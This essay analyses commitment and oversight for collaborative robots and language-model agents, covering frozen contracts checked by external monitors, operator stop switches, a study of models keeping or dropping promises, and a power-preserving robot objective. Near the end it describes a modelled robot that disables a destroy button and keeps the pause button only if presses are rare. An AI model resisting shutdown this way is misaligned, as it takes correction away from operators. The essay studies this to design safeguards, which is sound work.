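Qin and colleagues propose freezing a written contract while the model keeps learning. The contract states what the robot is for, what it must not do, which tools and bodies it may use and who may update it. The system publishes a hash of the contract, a short code that changes if anything in the contract changes. A monitor outside the model checks the effect of each proposed action. The robot can learn skills within the contract. Any change that would widen its authority, including a new supplier's model, needs a signature from the organisation that runs the robot and produces a new hash.

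The hash would show an operator that the contract had changed, but the firm holds the key and can change the contract without the operator's consent. The contract limits what the robot may do, and a robot that learns to stay at its queue gains no authority, so the hash stays the same. To protect the operator, the contract would need a clause against queue jobs like the one for the Airlock, and the firm would need the operator's signature to change that clause during a job. As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, everything also depends on the monitor judging effects correctly.

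Teaching the model the rule may not replace the monitor. In *Governed Individuation* (2026), a companion paper, language models repaired software and derived a principle from the actions a monitor had refused. The researchers had predicted that this principle would reduce violations more than a shuffled version would. The shuffled version did equally well with one model and better with the other two. Qin and colleagues conclude that the models had become more cautious in general without learning the specific rule.

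### An operator who can stop or leave

The order condition requires that the human cannot commit first. Suppose the operator can press the interlock switch, which blocks the robot's queue, both before and after clearing the parts. If the robot stays away after the parts are cleared, the operator gets 0 by waiting and 1 by pressing the switch if the robot then comes, so the operator has good reason to press it. A planner that predicts this sends the robot immediately, and the payoffs are 3 for the robot and 1 for the operator.

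In this game the operator leads by committing to a rule for responding to whatever the robot does. The robot also gets more than the 2 it would get without the switch. But the switch has to make the robot come. If it only turned the robot off, the operator would get 0 whether or not they pressed it, so the threat to press it would be empty.

The power to overrule the robot helps the operator only if the operator holds it. If a supervisor at another bench can call the robot away, the operator has to include that possibility in $u$. If three people each have an independent 20 per cent chance of calling the robot away, $u$ is $1-0.8^3$, or 49 per cent, and the joint job is barely worth starting. With a fourth such person, $u$ is 59 per cent and the operator should work alone.

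An operator with no power over the robot may still be able to leave the joint job. Suppose an abandoned operator can recover 0.5 points by going back to solo work, instead of ending up with 0. If the robot assists with probability $q$, the joint job is worth $q+0.5(1-q)$ and working alone is still worth $1-q$. The joint job is therefore worth starting if $q$ is at least one third, instead of one half. For a recovery of $e$ points, the threshold is

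$$q\ge\frac{1-e}{2-e}.$$

The exit also protects the human from a robot that exploits its lead. The robot's best mixed commitment is now to assist one time in three, which gives the human 0.67 points, up from 0.5 without the exit.

The operator's leaving can also reduce the robot's incentive to break its promise. The robot gains 2 points from having the shared space clear for a whole job. If the abandoned operator moves the parts back after a fraction $f$ of that time, breaking the promise earns the robot $2+2f$, and keeping it earns 3. So the robot has no reason to break the promise if the operator leaves by the halfway point. However, an operator who leaves very early risks losing the help of a robot that was only late.

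### Binding the robot or being able to correct it

The strongest reason to make a commitment irrevocable is that the operator has to act first. Anyone who can correct the robot can also take it away from the operator, who may be unable to tell beforehand which will happen. However, a robot that nobody can correct would keep its promise even if people learned afterward that the panel was cracked or that the robot's policy had a fault.

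The better choice depends on how often each problem occurs. Let $h$ be the probability that assistance turns out to be harmful and $H$ the number of points it then takes from the human. Suppose that people who can cancel the job always do so when it is harmful, which leaves the human with 0, and that they also cancel harmless jobs for their own advantage with probability $u$. The human does better with an irrevocable commitment if

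$$(1-h)-hH>(1-h)(1-u),\quad\text{or}\quad (1-h)\,u>hH.$$

If assistance is harmful one time in a hundred and the harm is 10 points, $u$ must exceed about 10 per cent. If the harm is 100 points, $u$ would have to exceed 100 per cent, so the human should always prefer a robot that people can stop.

Much of the conflict disappears if cancelling brings no advantage. An emergency stop should halt the arm and the queue, and the queue should stay locked until the operator has finished the job or agreed to abandon it. The firm can then stop the robot at any time but gains nothing by stopping it without a reason. The same rule could apply to retraining. If a fault is too dangerous to leave until the end of the job, the developer halts the robot before installing the new policy.

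That leaves changes of plan that are sensible but not urgent for safety. Suppose a rush order raises the value of the robot's queue from 4 points to 6. The robot would gain 3 points by leaving, and the operator would lose 1. If only the operator can release the robot, the firm can offer 2 points for the release. The firm then keeps 4 points instead of 3, and the operator gets 2 instead of 1. With the original payoffs, the robot would gain exactly what the operator lost, so no offer would benefit both.

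### Who can release an agent's promise

Philosophers such as David Owens hold that a promise gives the person who receives it the power to release the promiser. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models follow this rule in a simulated company chat. An employee, the creditor, asks the agent to do something once a condition holds, such as book a room when the agenda is final, and the agent promises to do it. Somebody later cancels the request, and another message then announces that the condition holds.

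Only the creditor, anyone the creditor has named, and anyone the company's policy authorises can release the agent from a commitment. Rank alone does not give someone this right. Wei and colleagues varied who spoke and how, how long the agent had to remember the promise, and whether its instructions included a policy on who could cancel. They used 1,080 of the resulting 1,440 episodes for the final test of six models.

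A model could fail by carrying out a promise after a valid release, or by dropping one without asking the creditor when told to by someone who had no right to cancel it. Each pair of figures in the table shows how often a failure happened, in per cent, first without the policy and then with it.

| Model | Carried out after a valid release | Dropped after an invalid one | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
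| Qwen3.5-9B | 67, 62 | 18, 13 | 32, 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53, 43 | 19, 5 | 36, 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32, 25 | 61, 56 | 25, 35 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21, 49 | 58, 24 | 29, 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4, 8 | 64, 21 | 35, 63 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0, 0 | 28, 1 | 50, 81 |

Some of the dropped promises were forgotten. Without the policy, the models failed to carry out between 8 and 64 per cent of promises that nobody had cancelled, partly because one type of request left out necessary information. But forgetting can't explain how the larger models responded to a direct instruction. When a colleague with no right to cancel told them not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise 89 per cent of the time and gpt-6.1-sol 83 per cent. When the creditor's manager told them the same thing, the figures were 97 and 100 per cent.

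Both failures would harm an operator in the work cell. If a passing colleague sends the robot away, the operator is left with a loose panel. If the operator releases the robot and works alone, but the robot still comes, it gets in the way and spoils the job.

The two failures have different remedies. Telling a model who the creditor was made it less likely to obey the wrong person, but made three of the models more likely to carry out a promise that the creditor had cancelled. Two of the three improved at this only when they also had a record of whether the promise was still open, and the third did not improve even then. Wei and colleagues then had five models keep their own ledger of promises. Without the policy, the models recorded invalid releases as valid in 42 to 85 per cent of cases. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna was fully correct 83 per cent of the time, compared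 with 49 per cent with the policy alone.

The chats were scripted and the promises concerned office work, so these rates may not apply to a robot. But they show that a formal right to release the system from a commitment gives the operator little protection if the model decides who has used that right. Ordinary software could record the commitments and accept a release only from the operator's badge or switch.

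Even perfect enforcement would leave two weaknesses. First, the company's policy can authorise other people to release a promise, so the company could add itself to the list after the operator has started. The policy in force when the robot made the promise should therefore govern that promise until the job ends. Second, the operator might release the robot under pressure from a supervisor, which a log of valid releases wouldn't show. Emergency stops should be exempt from the rule, because the robot must also stop for a passer-by who has a hand near the gripper but was never promised anything.

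### A menu of policies

If the human chooses the commitment, the human is the natural one to release it. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a robot that labels each of several buttons with one of its own policies. When the human presses a button, the robot is committed to the policy on the label. The robot decides which policies to offer and the human chooses among them, so each has part of the leader's role.

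The robot's score in this proposal measures the human's power, meaning how many different goals the human could attain and how reliably. Let $C_g$ be the probability of attaining goal $g$, with goals that take longer counting for less. With the paper's preferred setting, one person's power in bits is

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^2.$$

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives an example with two tasks, A and B, in which the robot doesn't know which one the human wants. If the robot labels two buttons correctly and the human always presses the right one, the human can reach either goal with certainty and has $\log_2 2=1$ bit of power. If the robot does task A at once, only one goal is attainable, and the human has $\log_2 1=0$ bits. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, the human has to guess, so each goal has a probability of one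 half and the human's power is $\log_2\tfrac12=-1$ bit.

Labelled buttons are therefore best if the human uses them well. If the human presses the right button with probability $v$, labelled buttons do better than acting at once only when $2v^2$ exceeds 1, so $v$ must be above about 71 per cent.

The 2026 paper includes a more general proposition about when it is optimal for the robot to commit. It assumes that:

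- the robot can bind itself to any policy that doesn't randomise
- there is one human, who is perfectly rational and thinks the robot might take any action it hasn't ruled out
- the human's goals don't depend on whether the robot has made a commitment
- the robot always selects the action with the highest score.

Under these assumptions, the robot can do no better than commit at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway, and this usually gives a strictly higher score than not committing. The proof compares the same robot with and without the commitment. The robot acts the same way in both cases, but with the commitment the human knows in advance what it will do. The human can then choose at least as well for every possible goal, so the score cannot fall.

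Here the robot has no incentive to break its commitment, so the commitment only informs the human, whereas in the work cell it was valuable because it made the robot do something it would otherwise avoid. The proposition therefore explains why a robot with this objective would offer a binding promise if it could, but it assumes that the robot can bind itself and gives the human no evidence of the robot's objective.

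The assumptions about the human are also demanding. In the 2025 version, the robot models people as expecting the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this to give the robot an incentive to commit, not for realism. Real operators also make mistakes when choosing from menus. If $\beta$ measures how reliably the human chooses, the best number of buttons is about $e^{\beta}-1$, or about six when $\beta$ is 2. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot generally can't communicate every detail of a complicated policy, so a button's label may leave out the condition under which the robot stays at its queue.

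A robot with the original work-cell payoffs could instead offer a menu with a single button, "assist half the time", which would give the operator 0.5 points. A factory can prevent this by requiring a button labeled "always assist when the parts are clear". An operator who presses it and starts the joint job gets 1 point, so no operator would choose the half-time policy.

Since pressing a button binds the robot, a mistake could have serious consequences. Heitzig and Potham therefore also consider a robot that asks for confirmation. If the human presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of a goal by 1 per cent, asking once raises the value from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the added delay.

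The objective does not guarantee that people can stop the robot. In another model in the 2026 paper, the robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that destroys it. It usually disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently reduce what the human can achieve. In one example, the robot's help raises the human's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the robot leaves the pause button enabled only if it estimates that the human will press it less than about one time in eleven. A factory that used such a planner would need to wire the stop switch so that the planner could not disable it.

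Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for the human. The robot had no menu to offer, and the human was simulated, so nobody yet knows whether operators would understand the labels or rely on them.
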